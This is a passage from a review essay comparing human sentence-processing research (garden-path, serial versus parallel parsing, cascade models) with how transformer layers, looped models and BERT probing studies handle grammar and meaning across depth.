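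Even if that explanation is correct, it doesn't show that the parser ignores word-specific information. Readers who predict an object before reaching the verb don't yet have the verb's information to use. Evidence for encapsulation would have to come from a case where the parser had the information and didn't use it.

### Visual and spoken context

Spoken instructions allow a test that doesn't depend on reading times. In *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". Until listeners hear "in the box", "on the towel" could mean either where to put the apple or which apple to move.

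Every listener saw an empty towel and a box. In one arrangement there was a single apple, already on another towel, so listeners did not need a description to identify it. In the other there were two apples, one on a towel and one on a napkin, so "the apple" alone did not identify which one was meant. The garden-path model predicts that listeners will first treat "on the towel" as the destination in both cases, because that structure is simpler. An interactive model predicts that when there are two apples, listeners will immediately treat the phrase as a description.

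With one apple, people looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials after the ambiguous instruction and never after the unambiguous "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box". With two apples, they rarely looked there, and no more often after the ambiguous instruction than after the unambiguous one. The verb "put" requires a destination, so the two-apple scene had overcome a strong verb preference as well as a structural one.

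Staged parsing can still be defended. People need about 200 milliseconds to plan and start an eye movement, so a shorter first analysis might not affect where they looked. The method also assumes that where people look shows how they interpret the sentence. Engelhardt and Ferreira (2010), who used the same kind of task for another ambiguity, write more cautiously that eye movements to certain objects "are thought to reveal" interpretations. Altmann and Steedman's model, in which grammar proposes several structures and context quickly picks one, also predicts the two-apple result. The experiment is a serious problem for Frazier's model but a much smaller one for parallel models with a grammar-only first step.

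Context does not always act so quickly in reading. Tily and colleagues describe experiments by Boland and her co-workers that used words like "duck", which is a noun in "She saw his duck" and a verb in "She saw him duck". "Duck" is more often a noun, and readers were faster at the word itself when it was a noun. An earlier sentence about Jimmy's pets, which favours the noun, or about everything Jimmy did, which favours the verb, affected reading only one or two words after "duck". Boland and Blodgett concluded that word-level information shapes the structure immediately, while discourse helps select among structures afterwards. The difference in timing from the experiment with the apples need not come from a difference in architecture, because that scene was in full view throughout, and a sentence read a moment earlier may be a weaker cue.

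Some evidence even goes against the idea that grammar limits which structures readers consider. Tabor, Galantucci and Richardson (2004), in *Effects of merely local syntactic coherence on sentence processing*, used sentences like "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team". Since "the player" is already part of what the coach smiled at, "tossed" can only begin a relative clause describing the player. But "the player tossed a frisbee" is a grammatical sentence by itself. If the parser keeps only structures that fit everything read so far, that fragment should not distract readers.

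The experiment compared "tossed" with "thrown", which cannot be a past tense, and included full versions with "who was". Leaving out "who was" generally slowed readers, but the slowdown was about 50 milliseconds per word greater with "tossed" over the four words beginning at the verb. Ratings of plausibility and grammatical acceptability did not explain the difference. The result suggests that readers at least briefly build, or partly build, structures that the sentence's grammar has already excluded. The experiment tested only 40 readers on 20 items in one rather unusual construction, but its result counts against staged or interactive models that assume every candidate structure fits the whole sentence.

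### Sentences that stay ambiguous

Competition has a more obvious problem with sentences whose ambiguity never goes away. Traxler, Pickering and Clifton (1998), in *Adjunct Attachment Is Not a Form of Lexical Ambiguity Resolution*, tracked readers' eyes on phrases such as these:

- "the driver of the car that had the moustache", where only the driver can have a moustache
- "the car of the driver that had the moustache", where again only the driver can, but "driver" now comes second
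- "the son of the driver that had the moustache", where either man can

Competition models seem to predict that the phrase about the son will be the hardest to read, while Frazier's model predicts that it will be as hard as the one about the car. Readers were fastest on the phrase about the son. Van Gompel and his co-authors built the unrestricted race model to explain this effect, called the ambiguity advantage.

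The result depended partly on what readers were trying to do. Swets and colleagues varied the questions that followed similar sentences. When people expected only superficial questions, they read the ambiguous versions fastest. When the questions regularly asked who the relative clause described, that advantage disappeared. So some of the speed probably comes from readers leaving the ambiguity unresolved. This does little to support a competition model in which the conflict always has to be worked through, but it weakens the case for a race model. Green and Mitchell's simulations of competition also give reason for caution.

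Lewis adds that a parallel model could produce an ambiguity advantage if the eyes move on as soon as the quickest analysis is ready. The slower analyses would then have to finish while the reader takes in new words. They might do so after one easy ambiguity, but they would fall further and further behind if several came in a row.

### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

Reading times show that people had trouble at a word, but not what they ended up believing. To find out, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, asked readers about the sentences they had just read. After "While Anna dressed the baby that was cute and cuddly played in the crib", many people answered yes to "Did Anna dress the baby?", even though the sentence means that Anna dressed herself. The standard serial and parallel accounts had both assumed that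 an analysis has no further effect once the reader corrects or drops it.

People might answer yes because they never repaired the structure, or because they repaired it and kept a memory of the mistake. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, tested these explanations with sentences beginning "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself ...", with "mother" in place of "father" in half of them. "Himself" must refer to the subject of its own clause, so its gender mismatch with "mother" should slow readers who have made "David's mother" the subject of "grew". If they still take her to be the object of "telephoned", the clause has no subject for "himself" to clash with.

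For comparison, some versions had a comma after "telephoned", which made them unambiguous. If readers repaired the structure on only some trials, the effect of the gender clash should be smaller on average without the comma. The effect was similar with and without it. In another experiment, with two-sentence texts, the first misreading still interfered with the next sentence. Slattery and his co-authors concluded that readers build the right structure but fail to clear away the wrong one. The clash experiment had only 24 readers, so it could have missed a moderate share of unrepaired trials.

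Fujita (2021), in *On the parsing of garden-path sentences*, pointed out another loophole. A reader who could not repair the structure might take the nearest noun phrase, here "David's father" or "David's mother", as the subject of "grew". The clash would then appear without any real revision.

Fujita also asked whether the misanalysis happens before the disambiguating word. Readers might instead leave a noun phrase unattached and struggle only when a later verb forces them to place it. In the first of two self-paced experiments, 80 people read sentences such as "John saw the girl after washing himself in the bathroom took some time ...". If "the girl" is the object of "saw", John is washing, and "himself" matches him. If the reader has already made her the subject of a new clause, she is washing, and "himself" doesn't match her.

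When "saw" was followed by "that", which forces the new clause, readers slowed down just after "himself" if the gender was wrong. Fujita found no such slowdown without "that", but readers did have difficulty later, around "took". They therefore seem to have committed to the object reading well before "took" ruled it out. However, the interval for the statistical interaction behind this result only just excluded zero, and readers who gave the new-clause reading a small weight might have slowed too little to detect. In Fujita's other experiment, the gender test came after the sentence had been disambiguated, and Fujita found evidence that readers do build the correct structure.

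These studies complicate the question of how many readings people keep, because a serial parser can build one structure, then another, and still have traces of both afterwards. Finding two readings at the end of a sentence therefore does not show that the reader developed them at the same time.

### Averages that hide separate trials

Lewis's example of a serial reader who chooses one reading 60% of the time has a direct counterpart in an experiment by Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn, which he considered the strongest evidence against serial parsing. It used sentences like "The report that the dictator described the country seemed to be false". At "described", readers could take "that the dictator described" either as the beginning of what the report said or as a relative clause picking out a report that the dictator described. Readers usually prefer the first reading, which turns out to be right.

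The experimenters replaced "described" with "bombed". A dictator can bomb a country but is unlikely to bomb a report, so the change makes only the relative-clause reading implausible. A serial reader who follows the preferred reading shouldn't notice the implausibility. Compared with unambiguous controls, readers had more difficulty at "bombed" than at "described", before any later word had settled the structure.

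A serial model can account for this if readers adopt the relative-clause reading on some trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an implausible reading delays anyone who adopts it by 100 milliseconds, and that readers adopt it 40% of the time. The average delay is then 40 milliseconds. A parallel reader who gives that reading 40% of the weight on every trial, and is slowed in proportion to that weight, has the same average delay.

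In principle, the serial reader's times vary more, because some trials have the full delay and others have none, but this difference is hard to detect in noisy reading times. If the standard deviation is already 150 milliseconds, mixing the two kinds of trial raises it only to about 158, and slow words, tired readers and other factors also add variation.

Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn also tried to rule out a probabilistic serial parser, and Gibson and Pearlmutter endorsed their argument in *Distinguishing Serial and Parallel Parsing* (2000). With nouns that are more often followed by a clause giving their content, the ambiguity caused less difficulty later in the sentence. If this is because readers choose the content reading more often with such nouns, then readers should also have less trouble at "bombed" with those nouns, but that correlation was not reliable.

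Lewis replied that a missing correlation is weak evidence, and explained how a serial parser could produce the pattern. If a noun often takes a content clause, that might make the clause easier to build without affecting which reading the parser tries first. Readers who started with the wrong reading would then recover faster with some nouns than with others, but the share who started wrong, and so had trouble at "bombed", would stay the same.

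After reviewing these cases, Lewis thought two kinds of model were still viable: a serial parser that chooses with some randomness and can reanalyse, and a ranked-parallel parser with a reanalysis component added. They are so hard to separate largely because each now includes a feature that once distinguished the other.

Lewis proposed stacking ambiguities to make the predictions of serial and parallel models diverge. After "Mary suspected the students who saw her ...", a reader can continue easily with "yesterday", with "dogs fighting yesterday", or with "jogging yesterday were cheating on the exam". A parallel parser must carry all eight possible structures through the ambiguous words, whereas a serial parser needs only one that it can revise. Some serial models predict faster reading as the alternatives multiply, because the added structures are simpler and the parser prefers simple ones.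 Lewis's only evidence that all eight continuations are easy was intuition.

Boston, Hale and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel processing and sentence comprehension difficulty*, built parsers to study how many readings of a sentence people consider at once. They wrote that many experiments had tackled the question but "none proved decisive", which they blamed partly on poorly formalised theories. Their parsers kept between 1 and 100 analyses at each word. They compared each parser's predictions with the eye movements of 222 people reading 144 German sentences.

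Surprisal predicted the fixation times at every setting, including when the parser kept a single analysis, so those results give no reason to prefer parallel parsing. A second measure, the difficulty of retrieving earlier words from memory, predicted the times only when the parser kept several analyses. Boston and her co-authors took that as support for ranked parallelism. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on their account of memory being right. They also used sentences from everyday language rather than garden paths, where the number of analyses should matter most.

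### Additive delays and overlapping processes

Long before these experiments, Saul Sternberg's *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969) set out a general method for finding stages, called the additive-factors test. If a task has two stages and the second starts only when the first has finished, the total time is the sum of the two. So if blurred print adds 40 milliseconds to recognising a word, and an unusual structure adds 30 to attaching it, a blurred word in an unusual structure should take 70 milliseconds longer. If the combined delay is clearly above or below 70, the two factors probably affect some stage in common.

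In Ferreira and Clifton's experiment, the effects of ambiguity and animacy were additive. Ambiguity slowed reading at "by the lawyer" by the same amount for both nouns, which seemed to place structure and meaning in different stages. Trueswell and his co-authors found an interaction, which suggested a shared process. But the reading time for a whole region can include a first analysis and a quick repair, so an interaction would also appear if meaning sped up only the repair.

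James McClelland raised a deeper problem in *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979). He described processes in cascade, where each one passes on its partial results continuously instead of waiting to finish. A simple version has two processes. The activation *x* of the first climbs from 0 towards 1, and the activation *y* of the second follows *x*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1-x}{\tau_1}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x-y}{\tau_2}$$

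The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how sluggish each process is, and the person responds when *y* reaches some criterion. Both processes are running from the start, and at the moment of response neither has finished. Take a criterion of 0.6, with τ₁ at 100 milliseconds and τ₂ at 60. One manipulation raises τ₁ to 140 and another raises τ₂ to 80. The equations give these response times:

| | Time to respond | Added delay |
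|---|---|---|
| Neither process slowed | 160 ms | – |
| First process slowed | 197 ms | 37 ms |
| Second process slowed | 182 ms | 21 ms |
| Both slowed | 220 ms | 60 ms |

Before rounding, the combined delay is about one millisecond more than the sum of the separate delays. No reading experiment could detect that difference, so a researcher using Sternberg's test would wrongly conclude that the system has two successive stages. The near-additivity depends on the settings and would disappear with a much higher or lower criterion. Additive delays are still evidence that two manipulations affect different processes, but they don't show that one process waits for the other.

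The same limit applies to more recent work on the order of processing. Tily and colleagues independently varied the frequency of a verb and the difficulty of a sentence's structure, using unambiguous sentences. "It was Vivian who Terrence lectured for always being late" has the harder structure, and "It was Vivian who lectured Terrence for always being late" has the easier one. They varied frequency by replacing "lectured" with "chided", a much rarer verb with a similar meaning.

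With common verbs, the 48 readers slowed down for the harder structure around the verb itself. With rare verbs, most of that slowdown came after the clause, and the delay grew with the difficulty of the verb. Tily and his co-authors concluded that some structural work has to follow part of the work of looking up a word. The result is good evidence of dependence between the two, and evidence against a parser that needs only the word's category. But a cascade would also delay structural work if the word's identity arrived slowly, so the shift does not require one process to end before the other begins. Tily and his co-authors themselves note that information can be available to the parser without guiding it.

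### What the experiments settled

Information other than syntax affects comprehension very early. Semantic fit can alter reading at the verb where an ambiguity begins, and a visible scene can change listeners' interpretation before the sentence resolves the ambiguity. Few researchers could now defend a model in which meaning has no influence until a phrase or clause is complete. Frazier's model is still compatible with these findings if it assumes a shorter delay.

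We still don't know how many readings of a sentence people keep at once. A serial parser that chooses one reading at random and a parallel parser that ranks several both remain possible, and lingering misreadings are compatible with either.

It is also unclear whether a brief syntactic step comes first, but McRae and colleagues give some idea of how brief it would have to be. Their garden-path model, which had a one-region delay, had an average error of 19.35 on their scale, against 4.60 for the model with no delay. When they shortened the delay to four cycles of competition, which they estimated at 10 to 25 milliseconds, the error fell to 5.34. When they fitted all the weights to the reading times by computer, the delayed model had an error of 2.77 and the immediate one 2.61.

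They still had a reason to prefer the immediate model, because with its new weights it could also reproduce how people complete fragments like "The crook arrested ...", and the delayed model could not. This argument assumes that people weigh the cues the same way when reading as when completing a fragment at leisure, which is plausible but hard to check. Without that assumption, choosing between the models would require detecting a delay of roughly a tenth of an ordinary eye fixation or less, and reading times are probably too noisy for that.

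## Which kinds of interaction a transformer's wiring allows

We know a transformer's wiring exactly, so we can rule some kinds of interaction in or out before running any experiment. Researchers who time human readers have to infer the human parser's wiring from delays in reading.

### Routes through the grid

The grid below shows the first four layers of a GPT-style model. The dots mark every vector that can change if someone alters the vector at "signed" after layer 2.

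| Layer | After | the | politician | signed | the | bill | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3 | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 | | | | altered | | | |
| 1 | | | | | | | |

Attention in each layer reads the vectors that the layer below produced at the current position and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up one layer at a time, either staying at the same position or moving to a later one. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) includes the same rule in its formula for activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one vector with its counterpart from another run. After the replacement, only vectors in higher layers at the same or later positions need recomputing.

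So a higher layer cannot alter a lower one, and "was" cannot alter the vectors at "the bill". Less obviously, a layer cannot use what the same layer or a higher one computed at an earlier word. If the model first computes something about "signed" at layer 20, layers 1 to 20 at "was" cannot use it, even if the model finished every layer at "signed" before "was" arrived.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested how much this limits performance. They had models track a position on a small grid through 100 moves and turns, where the effect of each move depends on the direction faced at that point. An ordinary transformer scored 68%. A modified one, in which every layer could attend to a summary of all the layers at earlier positions, scored 100%. On a task that involved tracking three variables through a short program, the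 ordinary model scored 33.7% with 4 layers and 47.4% with 8, while the modified one scored 99.1%. In the ordinary model, each update moves the running result up a layer, so the model eventually runs out of layers. Recovering from a garden path probably takes far fewer updates than these tasks do.

Generated text is one way for information from the last layer to reach the lower layers, because the last layer's output determines the next token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. They built a model that also passes on its probabilities for many possible next tokens, and tested a two-layer version on combining a series of reorderings of five items. An ordinary two-layer transformer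 could combine only 6 reorderings, even with eight times the training, while the best version of their model handled all the lengths it was trained on, up to 16.

When a model writes "no, the bill is the subject", those words become input that it can use from layer 1 onwards when producing later tokens. But if a researcher gives it a fixed test sentence, each next token comes from that sentence, so conclusions the model reaches in later layers cannot get back to earlier ones.

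In BERT, each position attends to positions on both sides, so the dots would fill every column of layers 3 and 4, including the one for "After". Layers 1 and 2 would still have none. BERT can therefore use later words, but a higher layer's output can't affect a lower layer.

*When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) measured how much BERT revises by running it from scratch each time a word was added. It compared each word's final-layer vector before and after, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. The next word moved the vector by 0.34 to 0.39 on average, and the word after that by 0.09 to 0.12. These figures come from control sentences that should need no major revision, so most of the movement is ordinary use of context, not repair. Each run also starts without any conclusions from the run before.

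### Three meanings of "interactive"

In one sense, processing is interactive if it combines several kinds of cue in a single step. A transformer's wiring allows this from the first layer. In "The evidence examined ...", the starting vector for "evidence" can already encode that evidence is inanimate, and the starting vector for "examined" can encode that the word may be a participle. Attention in layer 1 can copy the first cue to the position of "examined", and the feed-forward block in the same layer can combine the two. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *inanimate* + *participle* − 1) is active only when both cues equal 1. Training determines whether a real model has such a unit.

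In another sense, a model is interactive if it keeps several readings open at once, though this is really the question of whether parsing is serial or parallel. The wiring allows this too, since one vector has thousands of numbers and can support two readings at the same time, as Hanna and Mueller found. The model's output may not show this. Madureira and colleagues point out that a GPT-style model labelling parts of speech has to choose one label for "can" when the word arrives, even if its internal vector leaves open whether "can" is a noun or a verb.

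Within a pass, the wiring rules out only one of the three, feedback, in which a higher level of processing influences a lower one. A transformer can still combine all its cues from the start, so the main claim of constraint-based theories could hold. But a single pass can't literally reproduce a model in which a conclusion changes the lower-level processing it came from.

### Feedback as a series of layers

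The competition algorithm feeds each reading's activation back to the cues, but a transformer could still run it by using successive layers for successive cycles. Suppose one layer can approximate one cycle. Layer 1 takes the original support from each cue, computes the activations and adds the revised support to the residual stream. Layer 2 does the same, starting from the revised support. After 16 layers the model has reached the state that the algorithm reaches after 16 cycles, without sending any information back to an earlier layer. A cue that first counted against a reading can end up supporting it, because later layers work with a revised version of the cue.

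The model can't imitate more cycles than it has layers, and each layer has to learn the step separately. The lower layers also can't use the revised cues when they process later words.

Layers also don't correspond to a reader's processing time. The competition algorithm took 5 to 50 cycles in the earlier examples, depending on how evenly the cues were balanced, but Gemma-3-4B-it runs 34 layers per token no matter how hard the sentence is.

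A model runs all its layers however easy the problem is, but it might still reach its answer in fewer layers when the problem is easy. Curth and colleagues gave models chains of family relations to combine, such as working out how Elizabeth is related to her brother's father. In some of the larger models, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, but most smaller models showed little difference.

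The best evidence for treating depth as time comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025), which compared next-word probabilities from every layer with human data. Earlier layers corresponded better with fast measures (gaze durations), and later layers with slower ones (maze-task times and the N400, a brain response to a word). However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that later work by Kuribayashi and co-workers found the reverse in syntactically difficult regions, which matter most for garden paths.

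Riccio and Maturo themselves asked whether readers slow down at words whose prediction forms late in the network. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Here *s* is the surprisal read out after layer *i*, and *v* is the midpoint of that layer's step on a scale from 0 to 1. In a four-layer model, a word whose surprisal goes 8, 4, 3, 3, 3 has a resolution depth of 0.175. A word whose surprisal goes 8, 8, 8, 7, 3 ends at the same value but has a depth of 0.825.

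Across eight English reading datasets, people took longer over words that resolved late than over equally surprising words that resolved early. Accounting for how late a word resolved improved predictions of reading times about a third as much as accounting for the model's uncertainty about the next word did. The improvement varied so much between datasets that its average was not clearly above zero. The measure did better than a version with the layers shuffled, so the order of the layers carries some information about reading.

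*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) found that changes across layers also help predict human response times in tasks such as recalling capital cities. The paper explicitly does not match particular layers with particular moments in human processing. This is sensible, because a difficult item can delay both systems even if no layer corresponds to a specific time in the human response.

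Mamba, a language model that updates a running memory instead of using attention, computes something closer to a duration. Its "timestep" controls how much the memory changes at each word. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that this timestep predicts reading times even after controlling for surprisal from GPT-2. But it's a duration only within the model's equations, since Mamba, like a transformer, runs the same number of layers for each word.

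### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers apply the same layers several times, which makes them more like an algorithm that repeats a cycle. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* gives a simple version (2026) of the update:

$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{Block}\left(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\right)$$

The block is the same on every pass *t*, and adding the starting vectors *H*⁽⁰⁾ each time keeps the original words available. The model Huginn has two opening layers, four middle layers that it usually loops 32 times, and two closing layers. *LoopCD* (2026) counts these as 8 stored layers but 132 layers of computation.

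If we draw each application of a layer as its own row, the eight stored layers become a grid of 132 rows, and information moves only from lower rows to higher ones. A drawing of just the stored layers seems to show feedback because the output of layer 6 returns to layer 3. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a design in which attention operates only within a pass, and the vectors carried forward are the only link between passes. Such a model can revise its vector at "bill" many times but can never use "was" to do so.

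Researchers can also use looped models to check what "early" and "late" layers do. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for three stages previously described in ordinary transformers: mixing information between tokens, building useful representations, and refining the next-token prediction. In most of the models they studied, the stages repeated within every loop, and one loop often resembled all the layers of a comparable ordinary model.

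In Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, the early layers of later loops undid some of the refinement. Within those loops, the accuracy of answers read directly from the vectors fell and then rose again. So Ouro performs "late" processing in one loop before "early" processing in the next. A layer's position in the block indicates what it tends to do, but not when the model is finished.

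The looped model Huginn does not follow this pattern. Its mixing did not resemble that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues knew, and its representations improved for about ten loops before levelling off. The stages are also broad, since the researchers measured mixing by how widely each token spreads its attention. They did not test whether grammar comes before meaning.

*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that reuse layers, describes a comparison that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2025. One model ran a block of 12 layers twice, and the other had 24 different layers. Both were trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was slightly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). Having a different operation at every depth seems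 to help with general prediction, but the second half of a network can evidently do useful work by repeating the operations of the first.

### Finishing first without coming first

Suppose a model identifies parts of speech, structure and meaning, and each task needs one unit of evidence. All three tasks start at layer 1. The model gathers 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 units per layer for them, respectively, so they finish at layers 2, 4 and 8. No task uses the results of another, but the order in which they finish makes them look like a pipeline.

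A real pipeline could finish at the same layers. The last column shows what happens in each case if evidence for the first task accumulates half as fast.

| | Parts of speech | Structure | Meaning | Finishing layers after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 0.5 per layer from layer 1 | 0.25 per layer from layer 1 | 0.125 per layer from layer 1 | 4, 4, 8 |
| **Pipeline** | 0.5 per layer from layer 1 | 0.5 per layer from layer 3 | 0.25 per layer from layer 5 | 4, 6, 10 |

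Before the slowdown, both models finish the tasks at layers 2, 4 and 8, so a list of finishing layers can't distinguish them. Slowing the first task can, because the delay spreads to later tasks only in the pipeline. In an eight-layer network, the slowed pipeline never finishes the third task. Partial results would also distinguish the models, since after layer 2 the independent version already has half the evidence it needs about structure, while the pipeline has none.

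The opposite can also happen, where one process depends on another but nothing ensures that the other finishes first. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9b-it prompts in which someone with a fishing rod sees a bank, mixed in unrelated sentences, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. To answer correctly, the model has to work out which kind of bank this is before the question tokens take information from "bank". But attention at the question tokens reads whatever the vector at "bank" contains at that layer, even if the model hasn't yet worked out the meaning. The unrelated sentences delayed the interpretation of "bank", and accuracy fell sharply.

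Lepori and colleagues then copied the vector at "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, and accuracy rose. The copied vector passed through some layers a second time, and this extra processing might have helped, so they also held the vector fixed through all the layers in between. The results were similar. The problem therefore seems to have been timing. They counted a question pair as solved if any combination of layers they tried worked, which favours the intervention, but many attempts with random noise helped far less.

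### Is "pipeline" literally correct?

If nothing flows downwards within a pass, a transformer's operations form a pipeline by construction, which could be taken to mean that the psycholinguists' dispute has no bearing on it. Layer 5 needs the output of layer 4, and the order of the layers can matter a great deal. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer badly damaged one looped model on two tasks.

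But Frazier's model also limits the *information* that each step may use, since the first step chooses a structure without using meaning. Steps can run in strict order without this limit, as in the competition algorithm, where every cycle uses all the available cues. A transformer's wiring doesn't impose this limit, but a transformer could still learn to ignore plausibility for its first ten layers, which would make it staged in Frazier's sense.

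The residual stream also lets information skip layers, unlike an assembly line, where everything goes through every station. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, show that a simplified network with only linear layers is exactly the sum of 2ᴸ routes from input to output, where *L* is the number of layers, because a route can go through each layer or skip it. For 34 layers, that's about 17 billion routes. The division is only approximate in a real transformer, but information about a word can still reach layer 30 without any earlier layer having transformed it.

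The objection is stronger for information that the model has to compute. To check whether "himself" matches the subject of its clause, a model normally has to identify the subject first. If it does so at layer 12, layers 1 to 12 can't use the result at any position, a limit much like Fodor's encapsulation. This kind of limit affected Gemma's answers when it made mistakes about "bank". But the meaning of a single word is available from the start, so the wiring gives no reason to expect meaning in general to come after grammar. To show that a model does process grammar before meaning, researchers need evidence about what its early layers contain and use.

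## Probing studies and the claim that layers repeat the linguistic pipeline

The idea that language models handle grammar early and meaning late comes in large part from one study of BERT. Before neural networks became standard, many language-processing systems ran as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the sentence's structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT represents these steps in roughly the same order, from its lower layers to its higher ones, although nobody designed it to.

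### Edge probing and the expected layer

Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT's vectors without changing BERT itself. In their method, edge probing, a probe sees only the vectors for one or two stretches of text and has to predict a label. Anything it picks up about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT's attention. They used eight tasks, which would apply to "The senator from Ohio signed the bill because she liked it" roughly as follows:

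| Task | What the probe sees | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "signed" | verb |
| Constituents | "the bill" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "signed" and "bill" | "bill" is the object |
| Entities | "Ohio" | place |
| Semantic roles | "signed" and "The senator" | the one who signs |
| Coreference | "The senator" and "she" | same person |
| Proto-roles | "signed" and "The senator" | acted deliberately |
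| Relations | "senator" and "Ohio" | origin |

They then measured in two ways where each task's information sits. For the first, they gave a probe a weighted average of the vectors from all layers and let it learn the weights *s*, which add up to 1. The average layer number under those weights is the task's centre of gravity:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For the second, they trained a separate probe for each depth. The probe for layer 5 can use the starting vectors (layer 0) and layers 1 to 5, the probe for layer 6 can also use layer 6, and so on. The gain Δ at a layer is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to it. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by those gains:

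$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}_\ell - \text{Score}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose a probe on a four-layer model scores 60 with the starting vectors alone, then 80, 85, 85 and 90 as each layer is added. The gains are 20, 5, 0 and 5, so the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 30, or 1.67. A task with gains of 10, 20, 0 and 0 has the same expected layer, even though its probe gains nothing after layer 2 and the first probe still improves at layer 4.

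In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the expected layer rose from between 3 and 4 for parts of speech to just under 10 for proto-roles. Tenney and colleagues summarised the order as parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and then coreference.

### Single sentences that break the order

They also looked at what the probes predicted, layer by layer, for individual ambiguous sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers label "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role probe has identified "toronto" as what was "smoked" (slang for beaten badly), the entity label changes to an organisation, the sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. In later layers they label "china today" as a proper noun, an organisation and the one doing the blacking out. Here the part-of-speech label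 changes late, together with the labels for meaning, although part of speech is supposed to come first.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that the pipeline order holds on average but that BERT often departs from it on individual sentences. On their conference poster they asked, "Do the layers make sequential decisions?", which is closer than the paper's title to what psycholinguists asked about readers. The two sentences suggest that the answer is no, but they are weak evidence about mechanism. The researchers picked them from a set chosen for ambiguity, and a role label that changes before an entity label need not have caused the second change, since attention to "playoffs" could have produced both.

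The averages also combine easy and hard cases. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, so the probes could already classify most examples early in the network. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many labels. An expected layer of 6 may therefore describe hardly any actual example, since it could come from a large group that the probe gets right by layer 2 and a small group that it gets right only at layer 20.

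### Distance as an alternative explanation

Pipeline tasks differ in how many tokens they span, as well as in their level of abstraction. Coreference can link words many tokens apart, while the name of a city is often a single token. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, asked whether this difference explains the order of the tasks across layers. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last token that the probe has to consider. Using the 12-layer BERT-base and all eight tasks except part of speech, they measured expected layers separately for examples with short and long context lengths.

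The expected layer rose as they admitted longer examples of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. This makes comparisons between tasks depend on the mix of lengths in the test data. In the following invented example, dependencies have the lower expected layer at both lengths but the higher one overall:

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer overall |
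|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 80% | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 |

The overall figures are simple averages because the example assumes the layers add the same total improvement in all four cases. Slobodkin and colleagues produced this reversal with real data. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths. But when they kept only long dependencies (context length 9 or more) and entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

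To remove the problem, they gave both tasks the same mix of lengths and then compared them. If the dependencies in the table had the same mix as the entities, their expected layer would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6, or 3.3, which is below the entities' 4.3. In formal terms, this is a natural direct effect. For tasks *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *c* for context length, it is

$$\sum_c \big[E(\ell \mid c, t_2) - E(\ell \mid c, t_1)\big]\,P(c \mid t_1)$$

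For one real pair of tasks, this correction made the gap over 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. For another, it removed 86% of the gap.

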